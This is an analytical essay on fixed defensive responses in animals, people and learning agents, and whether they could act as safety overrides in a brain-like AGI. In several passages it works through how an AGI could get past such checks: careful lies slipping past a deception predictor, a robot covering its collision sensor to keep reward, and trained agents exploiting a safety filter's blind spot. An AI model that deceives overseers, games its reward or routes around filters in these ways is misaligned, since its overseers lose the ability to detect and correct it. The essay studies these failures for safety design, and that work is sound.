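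Claims about war are no better supported. The military historian S. L. A. Marshall wrote in 1947 that at most about a quarter of American infantrymen fired their weapons in combat, and later writers took this as evidence of an innate resistance to killing. In 1988, the historian Roger Spiller found no sign that Marshall had collected the figures.

People probably have some aversion to harming others directly, and indirect methods probably weaken it. But the evidence does not establish a fixed mechanism that reliably stops violence. People who hold back could be responding to distress, past experience, fear of punishment or a belief that violence is wrong.

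### Who made the change

The cases differ in what changed and in who changed it.

| Case | What changed | Who changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Pigeons peck a harmless key | The available action | The experimenter |
| Chimpanzees choose between numerals | How the food is represented | The experimenter |
| Children look away from a treat | The cue | The child |
| Children imagine marshmallows as clouds | How the treat is represented | The child, at an adult's suggestion |
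| Swimmers over-breathe before a dive | What the sensor detects | The swimmer |
| People cause harm with a switch instead of a push | The available action, and often the cue | Whoever provides or chooses the switch |

In half of these cases, somebody else provided the solution, so those cases show that a response can be bypassed but not that the animal would have found the way itself. Swimmers who over-breathe before a dive are the clearest example of people defeating a built-in response by their own planning. They need to know only that over-breathing lets them stay underwater longer, and many do not realize that it delays the urge to breathe without preventing them from running short of oxygen.

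Acting early can help a plan get round the response. The swimmer over-breathes before the urge to breathe begins, and a child can turn away before reaching for the treat. *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour* makes a similar assumption in its model of threat, where planning has more influence while danger is distant and Pavlovian reactions gain influence as it approaches. Pruning is harder to avoid by acting early, because imagining a loss can trigger it, however far off the loss is.

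## Where would fixed responses sit in a brain-like AGI?

How easily a brain-like AGI could plan around a fixed response would depend on what its designers built in and what they left it to learn. Steven Byrnes proposes a detailed layout for such a system in a series of online articles he first published in 2022. He describes the latest changes in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026).

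### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a Steering Subsystem, which does not. A part that learns from scratch produces useless output at first and improves only through experience, like an artificial neural network that starts with random connections. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The Steering Subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify most of its circuits, which produce innate reactions and supply the signals that train the Learning Subsystem.

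The Steering Subsystem can also act by itself. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects a dark shape expanding overhead seems to connect directly to one that makes the animal run. Byrnes argues that this arrangement makes sense when an animal needs a behavior from birth, or when a single mistake could kill it.

Such a circuit needs its own source of visual input. The visual cortex may learn to represent expanding dark shapes, but genes cannot specify in advance which of its neurons will do so, and therefore cannot connect those neurons to the running circuit. The superior colliculus, a visual area in the brainstem, can detect these shapes without learning to. For the same reason, Byrnes would give an AGI two separate systems for processing sensory input.

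Some evidence for the division comes from counting types of neurons. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews recent maps of the mouse brain, which show that the cortex and cerebellum contain the most neurons but the hypothalamus and brainstem contain the most types. Chen and Macosko suggest that a learning region can grow by repeating the same module, while each innate behavior needs its own machinery. Even swallowing requires dozens of muscles to contract in sequence while the animal is not breathing in. But this variety doesn't show what the cells do. More direct evidence comes from a 1982 study that Byrnes cites, in which infant rats appeared to suckle normally after researchers removed their cortex. Byrnes accepts that this is not conclusive, because the cortex is only part of the Learning Subsystem.

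The more controversial claim is that the cortex starts with no useful knowledge. Byrnes expects evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker to reject it, because they think the cortex contains innate specialized modules. Innate responses could exist in the brainstem either way. But if the cortex started with some concepts, genes could more easily connect responses to them.

### From a blow to a flinch

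*Intro to brain-like AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor* (Byrnes, revised in January 2026) gives the example of a golfer who often hears someone shout "Fore!" and gets hit in the face by a ball half a second later. The golfer soon starts to flinch at the shout without deciding to.

At first, only the blow causes a flinch. Sensors in the face activate a brainstem circuit, which tightens the muscles. The circuit also sends a supervision signal to what Byrnes calls a short-term predictor, in the Learning Subsystem, indicating what the predictor should have output a moment earlier. The predictor also receives many context signals about what the golfer sees, hears and thinks, most of them irrelevant. It strengthens its connections to those that tend to be active about 0.3 seconds before the supervision signal. Eventually the shout alone activates the predictor, whose output reaches the flinch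 circuit before the ball reaches the face.

The rule that updated the pigeon's action values can represent this too. If p is the predictor's output after the shout, and the supervision signal s takes the place of the reward, then

new p = p + η(s − p)

With a learning rate η of 0.5, one blow (s = 1) raises p from 0 to 0.5, and a second raises it to 0.75. A shout without a blow (s = 0) lowers it again. Since s only records the response that the circuit produced, the rule doesn't measure whether flinching helped. If flinching moved the golfer's head into the path of the ball, each blow would still strengthen the flinch. This would be Pavlovian misbehavior, for much the same reason as in the pigeon.

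Genes could instead hardwire a flinch to any shape that quickly gets larger in view. This flinch would work the first time, whereas the predictor has to learn from at least one blow. But the predictor can respond to cues that no ancestor met, such as the low ceiling of a particular room, and to learned ideas such as "I am playing golf". Byrnes points out that a brain can have both.

### When a circuit overrides the prediction

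The golfer quickly finds out whether the flinch was justified, but some predictions go unchecked for many minutes. Byrnes therefore proposes that Steering circuits have two modes. In "defer-to-predictor" mode, a circuit carries out the predictor's output and sends the same value back as the supervision signal. In "override" mode, it sets the response from its own information and sends that value back instead.

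For example, a person on the way to lunch may start producing digestive enzymes because a predictor signals that food is coming. If the meal begins with too few enzymes, the circuit overrides the predictor and increases production. If production continues for a long time and no food arrives, the circuit stops it.

A false alarm can persist when the circuit defers to a predictor. Suppose a fear predictor outputs 0.9 in a safe situation. The circuit produces fear at 0.9 and sends back a supervision signal of 0.9, so the error, s − p, is zero and the predictor doesn't update while the situation stays the same. If the circuit then overrides the prediction and sets fear to 0, the error is −0.9, and with a learning rate of η = 0.5 the predictor's output falls to 0.45.

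Byrnes sees this pattern in a story told by the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights in high school. A teacher had him stand at the top of a tall ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, then suddenly felt fine, and afterwards he enjoyed working on ladders. Byrnes suggests that a brainstem circuit eventually shut down the fear because nothing was happening, and that the predictor learned from this. But one person's recollection is weak evidence, and Burns may have just realized that the ladder was safe.

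An override can also depend on what the animal has learned. Byrnes discusses an experiment in which rats learned that a cue led to unpleasantly salty water. When they later became short of salt, they found the cue attractive, even though all their experience with it had been bad. On Byrnes's account, one predictor still signaled something bad, while another signaled the taste of salt. The Steering Subsystem combined the predicted taste with the body's need for salt and overrode the first prediction. Byrnes treats the two modes as a simplification and thinks real circuits probably take a weighted average of the prediction and their own calculation.

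Plans go through the same process. In Byrnes's model, the cortex produces a thought, such as going to the gym, and predictors estimate what will follow from it. Steering circuits use these estimates to calculate the thought's valence, or how good it is overall. If the valence is very negative, the thought disappears and the cortex produces another one. A fixed circuit could therefore interrupt a line of thought as well as a movement. This resembles the pruning that Huys and colleagues found, in which people tended to stop evaluating a plan when they reached a large loss.

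### Outputs, rewards and supervision signals

People sometimes talk about "hardwiring" an aversion without saying what the hardware would do. Designers who want a robot to avoid hitting people with its arm could build in any of these signals, or several at once.

| Built-in signal | What happens when the arm hits someone | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The motors stop | Everything the robot does before the impact |
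| Penalty | The robot loses points | How the robot avoids losing points |
| Supervision signal | A predictor learns to send the stop command earlier | Which cues come to trigger the stop |

Only the output specifies a movement, so only it can be a Pavlovian response in the strict sense. A supervision signal lets learned cues trigger that movement, as the light triggers the pigeon's peck. A single event often involves all three. When a child touches a hot stove, the hand jerks back, the pain discourages the child from touching the stove again, and predictors learn which sights and sounds came before the burn.

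A penalty leaves the planner free to choose how to pursue its goal. Suppose a fast route earns the robot 10 points but has a 20% chance of ending in a collision, while a slow route earns 5 points and is safe. If the penalty for a collision is 20 points, the fast route earns 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6 points on average, so the robot takes it. If the penalty is 30 points, the fast route averages only 4, so the robot takes the slow one. But a robot that understands how its sensors work may do better by taking the fast route and covering the sensor that detects collisions, which keeps all 10 points. Byrnes makes a similar point about an AI rewarded for increasing a bank balance, which could borrow money or hack the bank's website.

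A supervision signal contains more information than a penalty because it specifies what the output should have been. After a penalty, the learner knows only that something went wrong and has to find an alternative by trial and error. Byrnes therefore expects evolution to have used supervision wherever it could. But supervision is possible only if some circuit can work out the right output, at least afterwards. A built-in circuit can do this for flinching or stopping, but not for the next step of a mathematical proof. Designers of an AGI would face the same limit, so they would have to train much of its useful behavior with rewards.

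### A model of the dopamine signal

Byrnes describes these signals mostly in words and diagrams. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues, 2014) gives equations for one of them, the brief rises and falls in dopamine that train other parts of the brain. The model is a version of PVLV ("primary value, learned value"), which O'Reilly and colleagues first published in 2007.

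Primary value (PV) is the value of a reward that innate circuits detect directly, such as food in the mouth. Learned value (LV) is the value that a cue gains by coming before such a reward. The model also learns how much primary value to expect at each moment. Leaving out the influence of goals for now, it calculates dopamine as follows:

- when a reward is due: dopamine = PV − expected PV
- when a cue appears or changes: dopamine = LV now − LV a moment ago

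When a pigeon gets its first, unexpected grain, PV is 1 and expected PV is 0, so dopamine rises by 1. After training, the bird fully expects the grain, so the grain no longer raises dopamine. If the light now has a learned value of 0.8, dopamine rises by 0.8 when the light comes on. If the bird's peck then cancels the grain, PV is 0 and expected PV is still 1, so dopamine falls by 1.

The model keeps learned value separate from expected primary value because learned value has to rise as soon as the cue appears, before any reward. Expected primary value has to be accurate about when the reward is due, or the brain could not detect that it had failed to arrive. O'Reilly and colleagues place learned value in the central amygdala and expected value in the ventral striatum, which are both part of Byrnes's Learning Subsystem. Primary value comes from the hypothalamus, which is part of his Steering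 Subsystem.

The model's implication for the light's value on an omission schedule is less clear. In the equation for learned value, a cue's value changes only when a primary reward is present, which keeps learned values tied to real rewards. Taken literally, the equation implies that canceling the grain would leave the light as attractive as before. But O'Reilly and colleagues also write that falls in dopamine should weaken a cue when its reward stops coming.

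A larger gap is that these equations produce a learning signal but no action. They have no equivalent of the Pavlovian weight ω in Dayan and colleagues' model, so a modeler cannot use them to predict whether a bird that plans to hold back will peck. The modeler would have to add one rule that makes the light trigger pecking and another that sets how strongly this urge counts against the plan. An AGI designer who copied PVLV would likewise have to decide what triggers any fixed response and how strongly it counts against a plan.

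### What an active goal changes

The main addition in the 2014 version is the influence of goals. O'Reilly and colleagues distinguish between choosing a goal, when people weigh costs and benefits carefully, and pursuing it, when progress toward the goal matters most. The model multiplies the change in each learned value by g, the current activation of the goal it relates to, and adds up the results:

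dopamine = sum of g × (LV now − LV a moment ago)

They tested the model in a simulated rat that could find meat, water, sugar or vegetables at four landmarks in a maze. In one example, the rat needed both water and vitamins. It had learned that the vegetables were often bitter, so it chose water. The program then locked in this goal, and dopamine rose as the rat approached the water.

Suppose g is 1 for water and 0.2 for food. A step toward the water raises the learned value of water by 0.15 and so adds 0.15 to the dopamine signal. The sight of the food landmark raises the learned value of food by 0.5, but adds only 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the signal. The active goal therefore makes a small step toward water add more to the signal than a strong food cue does.

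O'Reilly and colleagues cite a monkey experiment that may show this effect of pursuing a goal. Monkeys were faster and more accurate on the second step of a three-step task than on the first step of a two-step task, although the reward was two steps away both times. Having already started the task may have motivated them more, but O'Reilly and colleagues acknowledge that more direct tests are needed.

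An active goal would not help the pigeon, because the light predicts the food it wants. The goal that motivates the bird to hold back also gives the light its full effect. According to the equation, an active goal weakens only cues for other things. Even for those cues, it weakens only their effect on dopamine, so a response that the brainstem produces directly could still occur.

### The trigger problem

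Innate circuits can detect a blow, a looming shape or a sweet taste. Deception has no such physical sign, since the same sentence can be true from one speaker and a lie from another. A circuit that stopped an AGI from deceiving people would need access to what the AGI believed and intended. But the AGI would represent these in patterns it had learned, and its designers would not know beforehand where those patterns would form.

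The AI safety researcher Alex Turner made a similar argument about genes in 2022. People learn their concept of death, so genes cannot specify which neurons will represent it. Genes therefore cannot directly build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear.

Yet learned ideas clearly trigger innate responses. An Asterisk magazine article about Byrnes's work gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired scientist, although no innate circuit contains the concept of a scientist. Byrnes agrees that genes cannot locate learned concepts, but argues that they don't have to, because a predictor can learn the relevant patterns from experience. For instance, imagining kittens shivering in the rain might make someone cry because a predictor has learned that such thoughts tend to come before tears. Byrnes calls these predictors Thought Assessors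 and suggests that the brain has hundreds or thousands of them, each with its own supervision signal.

Some findings in animals fit this idea. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of a learning center. Young songbirds memorize an older bird's song, and when they sing, their dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches it. A learned pattern can therefore affect a signal that trains behavior. But according to the article, Byrnes's theory is far from validated in its details, and testing it would probably require large new brain-mapping projects.

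Even if Byrnes is right, the solution works only where something can supply a suitable supervision signal. Touching a hot stove reliably causes pain, but no simple event reliably follows a lie. Suppose a supervisor presses a button after discovering that an AGI has lied, and discovers 60% of its clumsy lies but only 5% of its careful ones. A predictor trained on the button would learn to predict discovery rather than deception, so it would output about 0.6 before a clumsy lie and 0.05 before a careful one. If an output above 0.5 stopped the AGI from speaking, the careful lies would get through.

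Designers have options that evolution lacked. For example, they could search the AGI's learned model for its concept of deception and connect a response directly to it. Byrnes supports this research but doubts that it would be enough. The model might have millions of unlabeled entries and would keep changing as the AGI learned. A company that kept pausing its AGI to check the entries could also lose out to a less careful competitor.

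Designers could also train a detector in advance and install it in the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes thinks this would be easy for something like human speech, where the detector would only have to direct the AGI's attention and could make some mistakes. A detector for deception would be much harder to build. It would keep working the same way even as the AGI's concepts changed, but it could recognize only lies that left an observable sign and resembled its training examples.

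## What happens when artificial agents are given fixed defensive responses?

In a robot or a simulation, researchers can choose what triggers a defensive response, what form it takes and how much weight it gets relative to the agent's other learning. They can then measure how often the agent is harmed. The dangers are simple, such as collisions and painful squares on a grid, so these experiments avoid the problem of detecting something like deception.

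### A robot that turns before it hits

*Examining the Use of Temporal-Difference Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta for Real-World Predictive Knowledge Architectures* (2019) describes an early example from Modayil and Sutton (2014). A robot with few sensors learned to predict collisions, and the prediction triggered an evasive movement that reduced the strain on its motors. Modayil and Sutton called this Pavlovian control because the robot learned when to make a response that its designers had fixed. *The Frost Hollow Experiments* (2022) describes a version in which the agent makes its fixed response either when the event happens or when its learned prediction of the event crosses a threshold.

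The robot can learn the prediction with a rule much like those in earlier sections:

new p = p + η(c + γp′ − p)

Here c is 1 if a collision has just happened and 0 otherwise, p′ is the prediction one step later, and γ makes distant collisions count for less. If γ is 0.9 and the robot always drives straight into a wall, p settles at 1 one step before the collision, 0.9 two steps before, and about 0.66 five steps before. With a threshold of 0.6, the robot starts turning five steps from the wall.

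When the robot turns and no collision follows, the prediction weakens. With a learning rate η of 0.1, the prediction at that spot falls from 0.66 to 0.59, and next time the robot gets a step closer before it turns. After enough safe turns it hits the wall again, which restores the prediction. *Continually Learned Pavlovian Signalling Without Forgetting for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Control* (2023) deals with this kind of forgetting. The experiment compared how well several learning rules avoided contact and whether they kept avoiding it over repeated movements. The fixed response was only a sound, and the person controlling the robot decided what to do when they heard it.

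### Fear in a grid world

An evasive turn does little harm if the robot has no destination. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong, Lee and Seymour (2025) gave a simulated agent a goal that lay beyond the danger. It started in one corner of a grid and earned 1 point for reaching the opposite corner. Some squares on the way were painful and took away 0.1 points. One move in ten went sideways by accident.

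The agent had two learners. An ordinary instrumental learner counted pain as a negative reward and estimated the value of each action. A fear learner estimated F, the future pain to expect from each square. F did not include rewards, so even a large reward could not lower it. The agent combined their estimates as in the 2006 model of the pigeon, except that the Pavlovian bonus, now ωF, went to withdrawing instead of pecking.

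Withdrawal meant a particular set of moves in each square. The researchers found these moves by first training an agent in the same grid with punishments only, as a stand-in for evolution. The resulting reflex, like the approach response in the 2006 maze, already suited the map. An animal's reflexes have to work in places its ancestors never saw, so the simulation probably makes fixed responses look better than they are.

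The researchers tried three fixed values of the weight ω over 1,000 journeys. An agent with ω = 0.5 incurred less pain than one with ω = 0.1, but took more steps to reach the goal. With ω = 0.9, the agent did badly on both measures. A journey ended only at the goal, and this agent gave so little weight to the goal that it kept wandering.

In a second grid, which had three routes of varying painfulness, too much fear could increase pain. Raising ω made the agent safer up to about 0.7. Above that value, the agent tried to stay on pain-free squares while it searched, but the longer it searched, the more often an accidental move could put it on a painful one.

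The best fixed value of the weight ω differed between grids. One of the other grids had a moving predator that ended the journey if it caught the agent, and another had walls that hurt on contact. A designer who did not know the world in advance would therefore have trouble choosing a single value.

In another simulation, meant to represent chronic pain, the agent could also stay still, but it remained in pain if it did. With a constant fear bias, it often failed to reach the goal within 100 steps and accumulated pain by staying still. Mahajan and colleagues compare this behavior to that of rats that freeze when they could escape a shock by running.

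### Letting surprise set the weight

The researchers also built an agent whose Pavlovian weight changed with experience. It kept a running average, S, of how wrong the instrumental learner's predictions had recently been, whether too high or too low. With the settings for the first grid, the rule was

- new S = S + 0.06 × (size of the latest error − S)
- ω = 6.5 × S, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose S is 0 and the agent reaches the goal for the first time. The error is 1, so S rises to 0.06 and the weight ω rises to 0.39. If the agent instead lands on a painful square for the first time, the error is only 0.1 and ω rises to about 0.04. Because ω depends on how surprising an outcome is rather than how dangerous it is, a good outcome can make the agent more fearful in this model.

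As the agent learned the grid, the errors shrank and ω fell. It settled at 0.42 instead of 0 because accidental moves kept producing errors. This agent received almost as little pain as the one with ω fixed at 0.5 and took far fewer steps. When the researchers moved the goal halfway through training, it also adapted better than the fixed-ω agent, which kept to its earlier behavior.

Dorfman and Gershman's theory sets the weight on the Pavlovian response by how much actions seem to matter. Surprise is easier to calculate, and Mahajan and colleagues argue that it works better in large grids. But surprise is high both in a world the agent has not yet learned and in one that is noisy, so in a noisy world the agent's fear never quite goes away.

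The comparison also favored the flexible agent. Mahajan and colleagues searched for the settings that best balanced pain and steps in each grid, although nearby settings worked too. They compared the result with only three fixed weights in the first grid. Testing a fixed weight of 0.42 would have shown how much of the benefit came from changing the weight and how much from ending up at a good value. They claim only that some settings of the flexible rule reduce the conflict between safety and speed.

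### A reward the agent never learns about

A constant bias can also distort what the agent learns. In a T-shaped maze, the left arm held a reward of 0.1 and the right arm a reward of 1, but the path to the right crossed a painful patch with a penalty of at least 0.5. The right arm was slightly better after discounting for delay, and an agent without the fear bias went to each arm about equally often. As the constant bias increased, the values the agent learned for the squares leading to the right-hand reward reflected that reward less and less.

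This happens because an instrumental learner passes value backward through repeated visits. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first visit to the large reward raises the value of the final move by 0.1. The second visit raises the value of the move before it by about 0.01, and it takes many more visits for the reward to affect values at the fork. An agent that usually turns back at the painful patch rarely makes those visits, so it stops collecting the experience that would show the loss was worth taking, whereas people in the pruning experiments stopped thinking ahead when they came to a large loss.

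The agent loses by staying away if 0.5 points of pain really offset only half of the large reward, but avoiding the pain early on may be wise if it stands for damage the agent cannot repair.

Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that an instrumental learner that was more sensitive to punishment might behave much like an agent with a separate fear learner, so the maze does not show that the separate learner is necessary. If pain counted three times as much, the penalty for crossing the patch would be at least 1.5, and the ordinary learner would choose the left arm too. They argue for a separate system partly because the brain's circuits for Pavlovian fear are better known than any mechanism that simply magnifies punishments.

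### Touching a jellyfish

To test whether people adjust their fear in this way, the researchers put 28 healthy adults in a virtual underwater scene. A jellyfish appeared and changed color, and the participant either reached out to touch it or pulled their hand back. The wrong choice usually led to an electric shock, set at 80% of the strongest level each person was willing to tolerate throughout the experiment.

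People saw jellyfish of four colors, each shown 60 times. One color was safer to touch and another safer to withdraw from, and the right choice avoided the shock 80% of the time. The other two gave shocks half the time whatever people did. Halfway through, these two also became controllable, one by touching and one by withdrawing. If fear follows uncertainty, the tendency to withdraw should have weakened in the second half.

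People learned the task. They received 89 shocks on average, compared with about 120 for someone choosing at random and 66 for someone who always chose correctly. But direct measures gave little evidence of a Pavlovian bias. The tendency to withdraw in the first half just missed statistical significance (p = 0.0504), and neither its decline after the change (p = 0.76) nor the differences in reaction times were significant.

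The evidence for a flexible weight comes from comparing four models of people's behavior. The scores below estimate how well each model would predict new data, and lower is better.

| Model | Choices | Choices and reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental learning only | 8,202 | 12,539 |
| Adds a general preference for touching or withdrawing | 7,960 | 12,303 |
| Also adds a fixed Pavlovian weight | 7,948 | 12,296 |
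| Lets the Pavlovian weight change with surprise | 7,864 | 12,206 |

Most of the improvement came from a general preference, which for most people was to touch the jellyfish. A fixed fear bias added little. Letting the weight change improved the score for choices by another 84 points, so people's behavior changed in some way during the task.

It is less clear that their fear changed. In the model, a fall in ω also increases the weight of the instrumental values, 1−ω. If ω falls from 0.6 to 0.2, their weight doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, so the simulated person uses what they have learned more consistently. People might have become more consistent with practice, and none of the four models allowed for that without a change in fear. The task also only became more predictable. Mahajan and colleagues say that a stricter test would make some jellyfish less predictable in the second half. If withdrawal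 then increased again, practice could not explain it.

### Learning about pain separately

A separate pain learner does not have to trigger a fixed response. In *Parallel reward and punishment control in humans and robots*, Elfwing and Seymour (2017) proposed MaxPain, an algorithm in which one learner estimates the reward each action could lead to and another estimates the pain. The agent combines the two estimates to choose an action.

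MaxPain's pain learner values each action as if the worst possible moves will follow it. On a path along the edge of a cliff, ordinary Q-learning values a step onto the path by the best next move, which is to keep walking safely to the goal. The pain learner uses the worst next move, which is to step off. If the fall counts as 1 and each step of delay reduces that by a tenth, stepping onto the path has a predicted pain of 0.9. The agent will therefore prefer a route farther from the edge, which is sensible for a robot that sometimes slips. But an action ten steps removed from the fall still has a predicted pain of about 0.35, so the designer again has to decide how much the pain should count.

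*Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (2024) develops the idea with a policy that has a goal-seeking part and a pain-seeking part. The algorithm sorts the agent's experience by comparing the probabilities the two parts give each action. If the pain-seeking part gives an action a probability of 0.6 and the goal-seeking part gives it 0.2, the action counts as 75% pain-seeking, and the algorithm is more likely to use that experience to train the punishment learner. This improved the navigation of a small wheeled robot, the Turtlebot 3, in a simulated maze.

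Combining separate learners can still produce bad choices. *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (Mahajan, 2025) describes an agent that wants two kinds of juice equally and has to make two choices in a row. Each learner values the first choice assuming the second will suit its own juice. Averaging their estimates gives both first choices, left and right, a value of 5. But the agent can make only one second choice, so it can get at most 3.5 after going left and 4.5 after going right.

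Mahajan's solution is to have all the learners assume the same slightly random behavior that the agent will actually show, with a cost for departing from a default way of acting. The value of an action is then

Q = τ log(w₁e^(Q₁/τ) + w₂e^(Q₂/τ))

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the two learners' values, w₁ and w₂ are their current priorities, which add up to 1, and τ sets the strength of the pull toward the default. If the designer combines the rewards with the same formula, the resulting behavior is optimal for the combination.

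This formula is awkward for avoiding danger, however, because it is a soft version of taking the maximum and so mostly follows the more optimistic learner. Suppose a food learner gives an action +1, a threat learner gives it −1, their priorities are equal and τ is 0.5. The combined value is 0.66, whereas an average would be 0. Mahajan points out that the formula does not maximize a weighted sum of rewards. Adding the learners' values would give the threat its full weight, but the behavior would then be only close to optimal.

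Mahajan also simulated an agent near an unfamiliar object that brought no reward or harm. The agent had two sets of values, one initially strongly averse to the object and the other initially neutral. It shifted between them as its belief in a threat rose near the object and fell farther away. It approached and retreated an average of 336 times in 100,000 steps, compared with 12 times when it used only the averse set. Mice also go back and forth in front of new objects.

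Each learner in this architecture evaluates every action by its consequences, and innate fear is only a starting value that experience can revise. The proposal avoids Pavlovian misbehavior because it has no fixed response like the pigeon's peck.

### Cues for a search party

Two engineering papers, *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (Guidi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) and a longer version, *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), kept a built-in tendency to approach and avoid. In both, four simulated agents searched a building for a radio beacon. The building was a grid of 24 by 36 squares with walls, "gates" with a clear line to the beacon, and areas without GPS, where the agents lost track of their own position.

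The agents learned a Pavlovian value for each place, with gates as good and areas without GPS as bad. This value strengthened moves into gates, weakened moves into areas without GPS, and did not change any other moves.

In the shorter paper, which averaged results over 60 runs, agents with these cues learned to find the beacon much sooner than agents that learned only from the results of their actions. Agents that also planned with a learned model of the building did best. Shan and colleagues found a similar result over 40 runs. The full system settled into efficient behavior after about 200 attempts, and its agents stayed far from the areas without GPS, while planning agents without the Pavlovian bias passed along the edges of those areas.

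Shan and colleagues also found that agents with the Pavlovian bias came to rely less on planning. The bias kept them out of unpredictable areas, which made their simpler stored values more accurate.

The cues in these simulations were always accurate, since gates led toward the beacon and the researchers never hid it in an area without GPS. The experiments therefore resemble autoshaping, where approaching the light does no harm, and show that a well-chosen bias speeds up learning. An equivalent of the omission schedule would put the beacon in a place the bias makes the agents avoid.

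### Blocking the action altogether

A large enough reward can override all of these biases. If an agent with ω = 0.5 and F = 1 faces a dangerous square, and its instrumental learner values entering 1 point above withdrawing, the two tendencies are equal and the agent enters half the time. If the reward rises until entering is valued 2 points above withdrawing, then with a steepness μ of 5 the agent enters 92% of the time. The learned fear is unchanged, but the reward now outweighs it. Even small risks add up over time, and a 1% chance of a harmful action at each step becomes a 63% chance of at least one over 100 steps.

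Engineers can instead use shielding, in which a filter checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any it classifies as unsafe. If the replacement is always the same, such as stopping, the filter works like a fixed response that takes full control when triggered and has no influence otherwise. No reward can override it, but it needs a model of what is dangerous.

To the learner, a filter that always makes the same replacement in the same situation is part of how the world works, because choosing a blocked action has the same result as choosing its replacement. In a small world, a Q-learner that explores enough can therefore find the best behavior that the filter allows. This follows from how Q-learning works, but it isn't guaranteed for large neural networks.

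An agent can behave perfectly under a filter without learning to prefer safe actions. Suppose a robot at the edge of a drop can step forward or stop. Stopping carries a penalty of 0.1 for lost time, and the filter turns every step forward into a stop. What the robot learns depends on how its designers record the blocked step. The last column assumes a steepness of 5.

| What the learner records | Value of stepping forward | Chance of stepping forward if the filter is removed |
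|---|---|---|
| It stepped forward, at a cost of 0.1 | −0.1 | 50% |
| It stopped, at a cost of 0.1 | 0, as at the start | 62% |
| It stepped forward, with a penalty of 1 | −1 | 1% |

In the first two cases, the robot has never fallen, so it has not learned to avoid stepping forward. In the second, stepping forward even looks better than stopping, because the robot has never recorded a penalty for it.

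*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) compares two ways of training neural networks to balance a pendulum upright while a filter checks for "unrecoverable" actions. In the first, a backup controller replaced each unrecoverable action, and the network learned from the replacement. In the second, the network received a penalty for the unrecoverable action, and the backup controller then brought the attempt to a safe end without the network learning from the controller's actions. The networks trained with the penalty earned more reward and controlled the pendulum safely the entire time. The experiment used two learning algorithms but only this one simple task.

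Mistakes in the filter's model of danger can matter more once an agent has trained with the filter in place. Suppose a filter blocks 99 of 100 dangerous actions. An agent that acts at random will seldom take the one it misses. But if that action is also a profitable shortcut, an agent that learns from reward may learn to choose it every time. The share of dangerous actions that a filter catches in random tests can therefore be a poor predictor of how safe the trained agent will be.

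A filter that blocks too much causes the opposite problem. If it blocked every painful square in the T-maze, the agent could never reach the larger reward or find out that it was there. An agent with a soft bias still has some chance of crossing those squares and finding the reward.

Designers might want to use both, with a filter for known dangers and a learned fear for the rest. But the agent would never feel pain from the dangers that the filter always blocked, so it would not learn to fear them and would have no backup if the filter failed. To prevent this, designers could treat each blocked action as painful, as the penalty did in the pendulum experiment.

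## Would fixed responses be dependable safety overrides?

A safety override is a fixed response that stops or replaces a harmful action, whatever the agent's plan. The experiments with animals, people and small artificial agents give reasons both to want such responses in a brain-like AGI and to distrust them, though any conclusion about an AGI is an inference from these results.

### What makes them attractive

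An override usually reduces the agent's reward. Suppose a delivery robot could arrive sooner by pushing through a crowd. It loses reward each time the override stops it, much as a pigeon on an omission schedule loses food when it pecks. An ordinary reward learner would soon give up such a response, but many of Williams and Williams's pigeons did not. If stopping worked in an AGI as pecking works in those birds, losing reward would not easily train the response away.

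A fixed response also needs no deliberation. The brainstem circuit that makes a mouse run from an expanding dark shape doesn't need the cortex to identify the shape first. An AGI that plans by searching through possible futures will sometimes run out of time or stop searching too early, but a fixed response could still work in either case.

The third attraction is that the response works before the agent has learned what to value. An agent has to learn from experience, and learning inevitably involves mistakes, a problem Mahajan calls the survivor's dilemma. At first, a brain-like AGI wouldn't know what leads to a fall or how bad a fall is. A built-in response to a steep drop would protect it in the meantime, much as innate pecking feeds a chick that hasn't yet learned how to eat.

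### Objections and replies

Pavlovian responses are partial, and they vary, as the conflicting results with pigeons showed. An override that lasted in some systems and faded in others would be dangerous, because nobody would know in advance which systems would keep it. Unlike evolution, designers can give every copy of a system the same high Pavlovian weight, but copies with different experiences would still learn to predict danger from different cues. Copies that stayed identical would share their weaknesses, so a situation that defeated the override in one would defeat it in all.

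Animals also have few ready-made responses, and each suits only some dangers. Freezing does not help a rat that has to run to avoid a shock. An AGI could do harm in many more ways than a rat can, but a single response, stopping, would cover many of them, because a machine that stops moving usually stops doing harm. The exception is when doing nothing is harmful, as when a car stops on a railway crossing.

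A learned trigger may fail in new situations, and some kinds of harm, such as deception, have no physical sign to train it on. Early training may not last either. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes argues that programmers can choose only an AGI's "childhood environment". The AGI then keeps learning in the real world and adopts whatever behavior suits it there, like grown children who have moved to a distant city. But he expects its eventual behavior to depend on its innate disposition as well as the real world. That favors building safeguards in, because a fixed trigger, or a fixed signal that keeps retraining a learned one, could outlast anything the AGI learned in its childhood.

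The most practical objection is that false alarms give designers a reason to weaken the override. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a trigger catches 99% of harmful actions but also responds to 1% of harmless ones. In 10,000 actions, it would stop about one harmful action and 100 harmless ones. If each false alarm takes an hour to resolve, the owner loses about 100 hours for every harmful act prevented. That is worthwhile if the act would have killed someone, but not if it would have scratched a shelf. The delays may also fall on the owner when the harm would have fallen on someone else. Byrnes expects that if an AGI were too cautious to get anything done, its programmers would keep turning down its caution until it did useful work, and that the remaining caution might not be enough for safety.

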